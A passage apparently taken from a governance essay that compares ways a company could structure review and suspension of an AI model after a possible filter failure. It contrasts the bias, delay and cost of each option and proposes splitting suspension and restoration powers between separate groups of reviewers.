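| Separate objections | Both parties approved the model, but either can withdraw it | None | About 3 days | More withdrawals of harmless models |
| Recusal with rotation | Low, though the new reviewers are colleagues of the old ones | Some, unless the first reviewers explain their decision | About 10 days | A larger pool of specialists |
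| Wholly separate bodies | Lowest | The most, unless the investigators can question the first reviewers | About 28 days | Two teams of specialists, and computing for the inquiry |

The company could split the October decision between two groups. The original reviewers will probably be the first to see that the filter could be responsible, and they need only a suspicion to suspend the model. They are biased towards keeping it on sale, so if they do suspend it, they probably have a good reason. They could have the power to suspend the model, but only people who took no part in the March review could restore it, after questioning those who did.

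A reviewer whose objections the company had overruled in March might suspend the model too readily, much as Schoorman's overruled supervisors may have marked employees down. The suspension could therefore lapse after two weeks unless the new reviewers, who need ten days in this example, renewed it.
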